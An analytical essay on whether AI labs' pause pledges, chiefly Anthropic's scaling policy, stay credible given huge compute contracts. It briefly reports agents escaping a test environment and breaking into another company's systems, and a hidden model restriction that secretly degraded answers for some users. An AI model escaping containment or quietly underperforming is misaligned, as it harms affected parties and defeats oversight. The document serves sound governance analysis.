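# Credibility of AI labs' conditional pause pledges given large compute obligations

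## What the pledges and the compute obligations are

A pause pledge is an AI lab's published promise to stop training or releasing models under stated conditions. The usual condition is that a model has a dangerous ability and the lab lacks the safeguards to contain it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and about a dozen other companies have made such pledges since 2023.

A compute obligation is a contractual duty to pay for chips, data centers or cloud capacity in future years. Some of the companies that made pause pledges took on very large compute obligations in 2025 and 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations in November 2026. Most of this is for computing, and the payments run to 2045.

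A lab that owes money for computers has to earn money with them, and a pause may make that harder. A pause pledge is credible if the lab is likely to carry it out when the condition is met, given what pausing would cost at that point. A pledge that would have cost little to keep in 2023 may cost a great deal in 2027, even if its wording hasn't changed.

### What a lab buys computing power for

Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, use computing power ("compute") for training and inference. Training a model means running vast amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. Inference means running the trained model to answer users, which is what customers pay for. A lab pays for training up front and earns the money back later if the model sells.

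Dylan Patel, founder of the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis, said in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (August 2026) that labs usually use about 50% of their compute for research, 10% for developing the actual models and 40% for inference. Figures that the research organization Epoch AI drew from press reports are similar for Anthropic in 2025, with $4.1 billion for training and research and $2.7 billion for inference, or roughly 60% and 40%.

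The main training run for a new model uses a small share of a lab's compute. By Patel's estimate, the main run for Anthropic's Mythos model used less than 200 megawatts for about two months, when the company had about two gigawatts in total. Most of the remaining non-inference capacity went to experiments on new designs and data. A pledge to "stop training" is therefore ambiguous. It would idle perhaps a tenth of a lab's machines if it covered only the main run, but more than half if it also covered the research.

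Labs buy all this long before they need it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained why in an early 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. It takes a year or two to build or reserve a data center, so a lab must decide how much compute it will have next year before it knows how much customers will spend that year. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year. Amodei said that if a lab trusts the trend and signs for $1 trillion a year of compute, and revenue then comes in at $800 billion, "no hedge on earth" would save it from bankruptcy. A lab that buys too little has a milder problem, because it either turns customers away or serves them and leaves too little compute for its own research.

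Scarcity also gives labs a reason to commit to compute before they are sure of demand, because a lab that waited would probably find the capacity gone. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic told prospective shareholders that "the market for compute is intensely competitive" and that it signed contracts lasting from one to 20 years.

### The if-then form of a pledge

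Most pause pledges are part of a scaling policy, a document in which a lab describes levels of dangerous ability, called capability thresholds, and says what it will do when a model reaches them. Anthropic (2026) calls such promises "conditional, or if-then, commitments" in the post announcing the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

Biological weapons are the standard example. If tests show that a model could help someone of modest means make such a weapon, the lab must have two safeguards working. One is a set of classifiers, separate programs that read questions and answers and block the dangerous ones. The other is security tight enough to keep thieves from copying the weights. The lab pauses until the missing safeguard is in place. It does not release the model without the classifiers, and it should not even finish building it without the security, since a stolen copy has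 no classifiers. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, found conditions for halting both development and deployment in each of the three policies it examined.

Either half of an "if-then" pledge can fail to produce a pause. Anthropic reports that its thresholds, the "if" half, turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models pass the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing does not show that the risk is high. Someone at the lab has to make a judgment, knowing what a pause would cost. Even when a threshold is met, a lab can avoid a pause without breaking its pledge by getting the safeguard ready in time. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it switched on its stricter protections against chemical and biological misuse, at what it calls reasonable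 cost. This is decent evidence that the policy made the company build safeguards, but little evidence about whether it would pause, since no pause was needed.

Some pledges are also competitor-contingent, meaning that the lab promises to pause or hold back only if its rivals do the same or are behind. Such a pledge may be sincere and still never take effect, because the lab does not control whether this second condition is met.

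### Four ways of stopping, at four prices

"Pause" can mean several different things, and a hypothetical lab that Amodei described to Dwarkesh Patel helps distinguish them. The lab spends $100 billion a year on compute, half for training and half for inference, which supports $150 billion of revenue. Ignoring all other costs, the lab makes a $50 billion profit each year.

In a training pause, the lab stops building more capable models but keeps selling the ones it has. Its revenue stays at $150 billion and its compute bill at $100 billion, so at first the pause costs nothing in cash. The cost comes later because, in Amodei's view, a lab that only served its current models would fall behind and end up without demand. That cost therefore depends mainly on how long customers would take to leave, which is hard to know in advance. A short pause costs little, and OpenAI halted training for two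 weeks in 2026, according to Dylan Patel.

In a release pause, a lab holds back a finished model but keeps selling older ones. The toy lab has by then spent the training money and has not yet earned anything from the model. Its staff might still use the model for their own research, which would reduce the loss, unless the lab restricts internal use too. Patel said in August 2026 that OpenAI was doing roughly that with its Astra model, which it had neither released nor deployed widely inside the company.

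A restricted release, in which the lab gives a model only to selected users, is less than a pause. The lab still earns some revenue and learns how the model behaves in real use. A restricted release may be a sensible precaution, but it does not fulfil a promise not to deploy.

A full deployment halt withdraws models already on sale, so revenue falls to zero. If the toy lab cannot cancel any of its contracts, it goes from a profit of $50 billion a year to a loss of $100 billion, a far larger effect than that of any other stop on the list. People cannot usefully argue about whether a lab "could afford to pause" until they say which kind of stop they mean.

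### Firm and conditional commitments

How much a lab would still owe for compute if it paused depends on its contracts. A firm commitment is the part of a compute obligation that the lab owes whether or not it uses the capacity. A conditional commitment is the part that the lab can terminate, or that lapses if the supplier fails to deliver.

Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon are firm in this sense. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) explains that each contract sets a minimum, and Anthropic pays the difference if it spends less. If the minimum were $10 billion and Anthropic used $6 billion, it would still owe the other $4 billion. The Microsoft contract is partly firm. Anthropic generally cannot cancel it unless Microsoft breaches it, but can cancel blocks of capacity that Microsoft has not yet delivered.

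The headline value of a compute deal can be much larger than the amount a lab is bound to pay. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX, which runs data centers as well as launching rockets, $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, or nearly $45 billion in all, and that either party could end the agreement on 90 days' notice. At the full rate, Anthropic would have owed about $3.75 billion after giving notice. SpaceX could also leave, so the clause gave Anthropic flexibility but meant it could not count on keeping the machines.

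### From the first policies to the big contracts

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023 (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI adopted its own version, the Preparedness Framework, later that year, and Google DeepMind followed with a similar document.

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the UK and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which gathered the promises into one text. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists 16 signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google (with Google DeepMind), G42, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Google, Amazon and Microsoft made the same promise as Anthropic, as makers of models, and are also the suppliers to whom Anthropic now owes money.

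Each company agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless it adequately reduced them. In the fourth paragraph of the text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies commit "in the extreme" to "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep the risks below the thresholds. The pledge is very plain and makes no exception for what competitors do. It is also voluntary, with no penalty for a breach. The companies choose their own thresholds, with outside input, and may change their approach if they publish their reasons. In the UK government's announcement, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led an international report on AI safety, welcomed the text and added that regulation would have to accompany it.

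The large contracts came later. By late 2025 OpenAI had signed infrastructure deals worth more than $1 trillion, Fortune reported, and Amodei was calling such announcements "kind of frothy". Anthropic signed its contracts with Microsoft in November 2025, Google in March 2026, Amazon in April and SpaceX in May. OpenAI committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, by Epoch AI's figures. Dylan Patel estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each began 2026 with about two gigawatts of compute capacity or less and would end the year with more than five.

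Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy in February 2026, between the Microsoft and Google contracts, to separate what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Its pledge and its compute obligations were therefore changing over the same period, so anyone judging the pledge has to check which version was in force at the time. The order of events doesn't prove why Anthropic changed the policy.

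### The question and how to work through it

Would a lab with obligations on this scale stop when its own policy called for it?

One reason to doubt the pledges is that Anthropic's spending is largely fixed while its revenue is not. In its Form S-1, which a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public, Anthropic wrote that "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" because otherwise it could not meet its commitments. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many of its customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows the labs, closely reads the filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* and concludes that the company will not slow the pace of development on its own and is "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety". That reading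 deserves some weight, though a company is unlikely to emphasize a willingness to lose money in a prospectus, and Mowshowitz also notes that Anthropic was trying to sound like a normal company.

However, most of the stops described above leave existing products on sale, and a lab can cancel part of what it owes. According to EconoTimes, Amodei has also said that Anthropic sizes its purchases for low growth, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, so that it can still pay if demand is weak. That margin could also pay for a pause, but his statement does not establish that it is large enough, which would have to be calculated.

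Debt may also be the wrong thing to worry about. A lab with no debts could still fail to pause because its pledge is vague, a rival is close behind, or nobody with the power to stop the work wants to use it. At Anthropic, some of that power lies with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose financially disinterested trustees can elect a majority of the board (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). The evidence is fullest for Anthropic because it had to disclose its finances to sell shares. That makes it easier to criticize, so labs that have disclosed less must be held to the same standard.

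The first question is whether debt rules out a pause, since if it does, there is little point in going further. If it doesn't, the next steps are to establish what each lab's pledge promises today and to add up the lab's obligations, keeping the firm ones separate from the conditional ones. Both steps are needed to calculate what each kind of stop would cost and how long the lab could afford it. The remaining questions are who can order a pause, who can overrule them, and what the labs did when holding back was expensive. What would make a pledge stronger depends on which of these is the weak point.

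## Testing the argument that debt rules out a pause

Some critics think that a lab with large compute obligations will not pause, whatever its scaling policy promises. Their reasoning has five steps:

1. The lab's compute bills continue during a pause.
2. The lab needs growing revenue to pay those bills.
3. A pause cuts that growth.
4. Lenders, investors and staff would therefore resist a pause, or leave.
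5. So the lab's leaders will not pause when the condition is met, and everyone can foresee this.

Few people defend all five. Kahn supplies the first two, reporting that Anthropic owes much of the money however little it uses and that it expects its "revenue growth rate to decline over time". Scherer (2026), in *The SEC Should Block Anthropic’s IPO to Protect the Public*, points to nearly $900 billion of commitments and worries about who will bear the losses. Neither is writing about pauses. The law professor Ann Lipton comes closer to the conclusion. She told The Verge that the real limit on the good intentions of Anthropic's leaders is "the fact that Anthropic needs money" (quoted in Tangermann 2026, *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*).

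The fullest version of this argument is *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an online essay from June 2026. It rejects the charge of hypocrisy, since Anthropic had just faced real consequences for refusing the US military unrestricted use of its models. It argues instead that the compute contracts are "written around the brake never being pulled", and that the company's valuation makes sense only if revenue reaches $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. A pause would break that assumption. The essay also cites a prediction market on whether Anthropic's policy would ever lead to a pause, where the odds fell from about a third to about 2%. Traders clearly don't expect one. But the odds fell each time Anthropic revised the policy, so they may reflect the weaker wording as much as the debt.

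The essay conflates the pressure to pay compute bills with the pressure to satisfy shareholders. A lab goes bankrupt if it can't pay its compute bill, but disappointing shareholders only lowers its share price.

### What a fixed bill changes

The first premise is true of firm commitments. But if a lab owes a bill whether it pauses or continues, the bill alone gives it no reason to prefer either.

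Suppose a lab expects $60 billion of revenue next year if it continues and $45 billion if it pauses, because some customers would switch to competitors' newer models. It spends $10 billion on everything other than compute. The table shows how much it has left at the end of the year if it owns its computers outright, and if it is committed to paying $40 billion for compute.

| Billions of dollars | No compute bill | $40 billion compute bill |
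|---|---|---|
| Left over if it continues | 50 | 10 |
| Left over if it pauses | 35 | −5 |
| Cost of pausing | 15 | 15 |

The pause costs $15 billion in both columns. If the leaders would give up $15 billion for safety without the debt, the debt alone is no reason to change their minds.

The debt does change the lab's financial position after a pause. Pausing removes revenue that would have paid part of the bill, leaving the lab $5 billion short. With $20 billion in the bank, it can cover the shortfall itself. With $2 billion, it has to borrow or sell shares during the pause, which gives outsiders a say in how long the pause lasts. If they refuse to fund it, the lab goes bankrupt, and pausing costs the whole company instead of $15 billion. If the bill were $30 billion instead of $40 billion, the lab could pay it from its remaining revenue and have $5 billion left over. The size of an obligation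 is therefore a poor guide to whether a lab can pause unless it is compared with the lab's reserves and the revenue that would survive a pause.

Anthropic's reserves are large for now. Mowshowitz counted $131 billion on hand in October 2026 and a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the first half of the year. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that the November share sale raised another $81.3 billion and a private placement $26 billion. A short pause in 2026 therefore seems unlikely to bankrupt the company.

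A pause in 2028 could be harder to afford than an earlier one, because many of the payments for contracts signed in 2025 and 2026 will start between 2027 and 2029. Payments under firm commitments, also called take-or-pay contracts, generally start when the supplier delivers the capacity, and a gigawatt-scale data center can take 24 to 36 months to build, according to Gradient Flow's *The AI Boom’s Hidden Payment Schedule*.

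The third premise, that a pause cuts growth, depends on the kind of pause. In a training pause, the lab can move idle research machines to inference. Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel that when demand is higher than a lab expected, research "gets squeezed" and the lab becomes more profitable. So a lab that is turning customers away might earn more than usual in the first months of a training pause. But Patel thought a lab that stopped training would profit for two months and then lose its margins, because it would no longer have the best model. Two months was a guess made in conversation, though little would stop customers from leaving. Kahn reports that in June 2026 Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of contracted business still to deliver.

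### Amodei on buying too much compute

Amodei gave the clearest account of how compute could bankrupt a lab when he warned against signing for $1 trillion of compute a year, as Fortune (2026) reported on 14 February. Anthropic began 2026 with about $10 billion of annualized revenue, so growing tenfold each year would bring it to $100 billion after one year and $1 trillion after two. Amodei said that if a lab had committed to that much compute and growth were only fivefold, or came a year late, "then you go bankrupt".

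Amodei was talking about misjudged demand and did not mention pauses, but a pause that delays growth by a year has the same effect on a lab's accounts as a forecast that was a year too early. The debt argument is correct for a lab that bought enough compute for the whole growth trend, because if its revenue then stayed at $100 billion for a year, it would face a compute bill ten times as large.

He offered the example to explain why Anthropic does not buy that much. It sells mainly to businesses, which he considers less fickle than consumers, and has better margins, so "things would have to go pretty badly for us to be in financial trouble". He had the impression that some other companies "have not written down the spreadsheet", though he didn't name them and they are his competitors. His assurance about Anthropic also predates the company's 2026 contracts with Google, Amazon and SpaceX.

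Even if the margin is still there, a reserve that could cover either a year of weak demand or a year's pause may not cover both. Weak demand and a pause might well coincide, for example if a serious accident frightened customers away and also gave the lab its reason to pause.

Amodei also made a point that supports the debt argument. He said labs don't put all their compute into training because without revenue they "couldn't raise money" or sign compute deals for the following year. A long pause would thus reduce a lab's future computing power as well as its current sales. *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in the same interview he admitted his company struggles to balance safety with profits.

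### What lenders, shareholders and staff would do

The fourth premise groups together parties that want different things. Lenders want their payments. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a deal in which investors committed $34.5 billion of debt to equip Anthropic with Google's AI chips. A company created for the deal borrows the money, buys the machines and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover money from the machines. Broadcom, a chip company that profits from the deal, then covers any remaining shortfall on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported $29 billion.

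These lenders have little reason to object to a training pause as long as the lease payments arrive. The lenders of the remaining $4.5 billion are more exposed, because they have no backing from Broadcom and the other lenders get repaid first. They charge 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest protected part of the debt. A pause would probably do more harm to the terms of the next loan than to this one, because new lenders could ask for a higher rate or more backing from suppliers.

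Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that if Anthropic makes safety decisions that hurt its profits, "the stock price will react" and investors will have reasons to pressure the company. Amodei replied on the day of the listing that the money puts Anthropic in a stronger position and "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing". They may both be right. Selling shares raises money that Anthropic never has to repay, so it can afford a longer pause, but it also creates many shareholders who would dislike one and could sell their shares in response.

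Many of those people work at Anthropic. NPR puts the combined holdings of the company's 5,300 employees at an estimated $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each, so a fall in the share price would cost them a lot. They might also have less to do during a pause. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, an older online post, raises this problem and suggests giving staff advance notice of a likely pause, keeping an up-to-date plan for moving them to other work, and offering paid leave.

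However, some of the strongest calls to slow down have come from staff. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Leo Gao of OpenAI compares the coming acceleration of AI to a runaway nuclear reaction and says that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has written that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. A lab that refused to pause might also lose staff, although Gao was not asking OpenAI to stop alone.

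OpenAI has also provided a counterexample to the conclusion. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), it paused parts of its frontier development after its agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had enormous compute obligations at the time, so debt does not rule out every pause. But the pause was partial and followed a public embarrassment, so it is weak evidence that a lab would begin a long pause before anything had gone wrong.

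### Why a contract is easier to believe than a policy

Even if debt does not force a lab to continue, outsiders may reasonably trust its contracts more than its pledge. The theory of commitment explains why. The economist Thomas Schelling writes in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so its enemy has to believe that it will fight. Similarly, a lab that wanted people to believe it would pause would have to make it hard for itself to continue.

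In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described a related problem, now called time inconsistency, in which a plan that is best when announced is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. In one of their examples, a government tries to keep people from building houses on a flood plain by announcing that it will not build dams to protect them. But once the houses are there, protecting them is better than letting them flood. People can foresee this, so they build. A pause pledge has the same weakness. Announcing it in 2023 was easy and helped a lab's reputation, but carrying it out in 2027 might mean losing customers to a rival. Even a lab without debts would face this problem, but debt makes the temptation to break the pledge greater where a pause would threaten the lab's survival.

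The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, has applied this kind of thinking to AI. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* defines costly signals as pledges or actions for which the sender pays a political, reputational or monetary price if it backs down. CSET distinguishes four kinds:

- Tying hands means making a public commitment, such as a statement of AI policy.
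- Sunk costs are ones the sender accepts from the start, such as the cost of building testing facilities.
- Installment costs fall due later, such as the cost of continued verification.
- Reducible costs come up front, but the sender may be able to earn them back.

A scaling policy is a case of tying hands, because a lab loses little unless it breaks the policy, and then the damage is mostly to its reputation. A compute contract is harder to classify. The payments come later, as with installment costs, and the lab can earn them back by selling what the computers produce, as with reducible costs. A lab that expected to stop for a long time would be foolish to sign one, so when a lab does sign, outsiders learn that it expects to keep growing.

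In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) tested the four kinds of signaling cost in experiments. All four could make a signal more believable when costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when costs were low. Quek studied international relations, so the result may not apply to AI labs. If it does, a scaling policy will persuade people only when breaking it is expensive.

The contract also involves a supplier with money at stake, and the lab cannot change the sum or the date without the supplier's agreement. With a scaling policy, the lab writes the threshold, judges whether a model has reached it and can amend the text. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* objects to Anthropic's statement in its 2026 policy that it "cannot" commit to certain practices alone, and suggests that "will not" is more accurate. The same correction applies to the debt argument, at least for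 a lab with money in the bank, because its contracts oblige it to pay for computers but not to train a more dangerous model on them.

### Bending the pledge before it falls due

Financial pressure may mostly affect earlier decisions, so that the lab never has to refuse a pause. A lab could describe a threshold more loosely before a model reaches it, run another round of tests after a worrying result, decide that a half-finished safeguard is good enough, or rewrite the policy. Each step might have a decent argument behind it, and nobody would have to lie. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, imagines a meeting where the safety team wants more testing, the sales team wants the release, and the finance chief sees "a hole opening in the quarter".

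Two essays compare Anthropic's policy changes with its valuation, which was about $4 billion when it published its first policy in 2023 and $380 billion when it removed the commitment to pause in February 2026. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* presents a trend in which each weakening came at a higher valuation. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* gives similar dates but declines to claim that the valuation caused the change. That caution seems right, because the valuation grew so fast that almost any policy change, good or bad, would have come at a higher valuation than the one before. The first loosening on the list, in October 2024, also came more than a year before the Microsoft contract, so that contract cannot explain it.

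A more recent case is just as hard to interpret. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that Anthropic was trying to relax some of the safeguards on its Mythos and Fable models in September, shortly before its public filing. Either a need for revenue or safeguards that blocked too many harmless requests could explain this.

The timing of a change would help to tell the difference, since loosening a threshold just after a model has come close to it looks much worse than doing so when no model is near. A full list of test runs, including the ones a lab set aside, would show whether it had kept testing until it got the answer it wanted. Sharma proposes that whoever overrides a safeguard should put their name and reasons on record before the release. He also suggests that the finance chief work out the cost of a 90-day delay before the board approves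 a launch. A board that has never seen such a figure has probably not treated delay as a real option.

Outsiders can only react to what they can see. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the accompanying 319-page document mentioned a restriction, hidden from users, that made the model give worse answers when someone appeared to be using it to build a rival's frontier system. Researchers found the passage within hours, and about a day later Anthropic apologized and made the restriction visible, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. But a decision to accept a weak test result during training might never appear in a public document. Anthropic's commitment to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" could help, because it covers the company's training processes as well as its finished models (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*).

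### Reasons to pause despite the bills

A catastrophe could cost a lab far more than a pause. Suppose a disaster would destroy $300 billion of the value of the lab in the table. A pause that cost $15 billion would then be worthwhile for its owners if it lowered the chance of disaster by more than five percentage points, even if they cared only about themselves. Debt can weaken this reasoning because owners lose at most what the company is worth after its debts. The owners of a nearly bankrupt lab have little left to lose, and its lenders and the public bear the rest of the harm.

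If a lab doesn't pause, someone else may also stop it, on worse terms. Three days after the release of Fable 5, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable or Mythos, following a report that a user had bypassed the safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* expresses doubt that the order was justified, but the episode still shows that a lab can lose sales by releasing a model as well as by holding one back.

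Caution may bring in revenue too. The same essay argues that Anthropic's refusal of the military's terms, which lost it a $200 million contract, improved its reputation among businesses that want AI they can trust. Its valuation rose from $380 billion to $965 billion between February and May 2026. Reputation can't explain much of that rise, because annualized revenue grew about fivefold between the end of 2025 and May, by Epoch AI's figures. The essay also acknowledges that customers reward only restraint they can see, such as a public refusal, so they can't reward a decision not to train something. SaferAI, a group that grades labs' risk management, lowered Anthropic's score twice, and investors did not seem to care. Reputation is therefore a better reason for a release pause than for a training pause.

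### Competition as the simpler explanation

Much of the reluctance to pause that the debt argument attributes to debt would exist without it, because labs compete with each other. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause alone, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that such commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa sees "zero chance" of a slowdown because, he says, Elon Musk, who runs a rival lab, would never slow down. Neither mentions compute bills. Amodei, too, wants labs to slow down together, which he thinks would give them time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

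Comparing labs is one way to separate the two explanations. If debt is the main cause, a lab with a rich parent company, such as Google DeepMind, should keep to its thresholds more faithfully than a lab that depends on its next round of financing. The two should behave much alike if the main cause is competition.

The lab in the table loses $15 billion by pausing because its customers can go to a rival with a newer model. If the rivals paused as well, most of those customers would stay, and the lab could pay its $40 billion bill much as before. Competition causes most of the loss from a pause, and the lab's debt and reserves together determine whether it can cover that loss. Cancelling the debt would save a lab close to bankruptcy, but every lab would still stand to lose $15 billion by pausing first.

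## Reading the pledge: Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

When Anthropic withdrew the central promise of its scaling policy in February 2026, it also gave competition as the reason. The company has published nine versions of the policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. The latest, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current when it updated its policy page on 2 December.

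The table compares what would trigger a pause under each version of the policy, what Anthropic promises to do then, and what would excuse it from that promise. The authority to amend the policy has hardly changed. Anthropic's board approves amendments after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Under the current rules, the company can publish a new version on the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no warning.

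| Version | What sets off a pause | What Anthropic promises | What excuses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Models are about to reach the next safety level and its safeguards are not ready | To pause training or delay release, and to plan its finances for that | An extreme emergency, such as a reckless rogue state |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to February 2026) | A model reaches a capability threshold and the required safeguards are missing | Not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards | Temporary measures that protect as well, or a rival that passes the threshold without safeguards |
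| 3.0 (February 2026) | A "highly capable" model, together with a condition about competitors | To delay as long as needed | Competitors that are close behind and not demonstrably safe, or too little evidence about them |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | The same, with a revised definition of "highly capable" | The same, and to "strongly consider" pausing in other cases | The same |

### The 2023 promise and the money to keep it

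The first version sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modeled on the safety levels of biology laboratories. Each level paired a description of dangerous abilities with a list of safeguards. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organization GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

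The pledge applied regardless of what rivals did, with one exception, which would not have covered ordinary commercial rivalry. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions after consulting governments if, for example, a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was close.

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic also committed to managing its plans and finances so that it could support a pause in training or a long delay between training a model and releasing it. During a pause, it would work on the missing safeguards and keep serving its existing models to its partners. The commitment therefore did not include a full halt to deployment.

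The promise was vague. Anthropic named no length of pause and no size of reserve, and outsiders had no way to check whether it complied. But unlike most pause pledges, this one applied long before any pause was due, because a lab keeps or breaks this kind of promise when it signs a contract. If the promise had still been in force when Anthropic signed with Google in March 2026, someone at the company would have had to ask whether Anthropic could pay the minimum while training was paused. A contract with an exit clause, like the one with SpaceX, would have looked better than one without.

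Anthropic appears to have dropped the promise to keep a pause affordable when it rewrote the policy in October 2024. It promised instead to write procedures for incidents, including a pause in training, and to rehearse them. Rehearsals are useful, but they don't cover the cost of a pause. Neither version 3.0 nor version 3.4 mentions funding one, and the policy's changelog doesn't mention the removal. If the removal did happen in 2024, it came before the large compute contracts, but those contracts made it matter more. Anthropic signed them with Google, Amazon and SpaceX without any published promise to keep a pause affordable.

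The closest surviving provision concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy and whose duties include "reviewing major contracts (e.g., deployment partnerships) for consistency with this policy". A compute contract worth tens of billions of dollars surely qualifies. But no clause requires contracts to leave room for a pause, so the officer has little to check them against. Amodei's habit of buying compute for low growth may leave some room, but he can change that habit without telling anyone.

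### The same promise with looser tests

In version 2.0 Anthropic kept its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but changed how it would decide whether safeguards were needed. It now had to make a positive case that a model was still far enough from each threshold, whereas the first version had specified tests in advance. Anthropic argued that fixed tests can miss new dangers and go out of date quickly. The new rule is stricter on paper, since the company must argue that a model is safe rather than wait for a test to show danger. But it also replaced a test result, which outsiders might have been able to check, with the company's own judgment.

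Other changes more clearly relaxed the policy. Anthropic had treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a trigger for stronger safeguards, but now treated it as a "checkpoint" that would prompt more testing. It also extended the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six. Anthropic disclosed that it had recently finished one round of tests three days late, and argued that the short deadline led to rushed work. The delay was trivial and the argument is reasonable, but Anthropic did rewrite the rule after missing the deadline.

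Under Version 2.0, Anthropic might also lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to act. The promise to pause therefore already depended partly on what competitors did, sixteen months before the rewrite that made this condition widely known.

In May 2025, shortly before activating ASL-3 protections for the first time, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for that level. The standard already didn't require protection against the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, and version 2.2 of the policy extended that exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that very few employees would be capable of stealing one. That is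 a fair description of the biological threat, but the change also made the standard easier to meet in the same month that Anthropic had to meet it.

### February 2026: the promise to pause alone goes

In version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic divided its safeguards into those it planned to carry out whatever others did and a more demanding set that it recommended to the whole industry, itself included. Of the second set, it wrote, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Under the older policy, once a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic had to have the matching safeguards or stop.

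For biological weapons, for example, Anthropic promises in its current policy to keep its existing protections at least as strong as they are now. It expects to meet the industry standard but does not guarantee that it will. It makes no separate promise to pause if its existing protections fail.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem", in which parties acting separately produce a result none of them wants. According to the policy, the risk to society depends on every developer. If a careful lab stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful lab could no longer do safety research at the frontier. The explanation does not mention debt, contracts or investors.

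Anthropic added that "this situation has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for, which is an odd reason to remove a promise. The exception in version 2.0 already covered a rival who raced ahead without safeguards, so Anthropic could have kept its commitment and used the exception if needed. To use it, Anthropic would have had to show that a particular rival was behaving dangerously, whereas version 3.0 requires a pause only once Anthropic has shown that its competitors are safe or far behind.

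Kaplan, the chief science officer, denied to TIME that the change was a U-turn and argued that it would help nobody for Anthropic to stop training models. Holden Karnofsky, who led the drafting, was franker in an online post the same day, writing for himself and not for the company. He had pushed for the change for about a year and took much of the responsibility for it. He thought the old requirements had distorted Anthropic's safety work. He pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy, but he accepted that many people had thought Anthropic was binding itself to pause whatever its rivals did, and that the company was responsible for that impression.

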